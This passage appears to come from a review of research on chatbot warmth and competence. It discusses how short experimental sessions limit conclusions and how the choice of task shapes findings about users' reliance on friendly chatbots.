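Most experiments end after a few minutes. Sun and Wang's conversations lasted 5.8 minutes on average, which they compare with about 7 minutes for a typical ChatGPT session, so their study represents a single session fairly well but not regular use. Users can notice warmth in the first line, but they often have to try advice to find out whether it was good. Competence may therefore matter more over weeks, as the student learns whether Maya's breathing exercise works. Authenticity is harder to predict. Seitz's chatbots repeated their sympathetic phrases three or four times in one conversation, and daily users might find such repetition increasingly false or stop noticing it.

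The choice of task similarly affects conclusions about reliance. If a friendly manner makes people a little more willing to accept any answer, it will look helpful in an experiment where the chatbot gives only correct answers and harmful in one where it gives only false answers.
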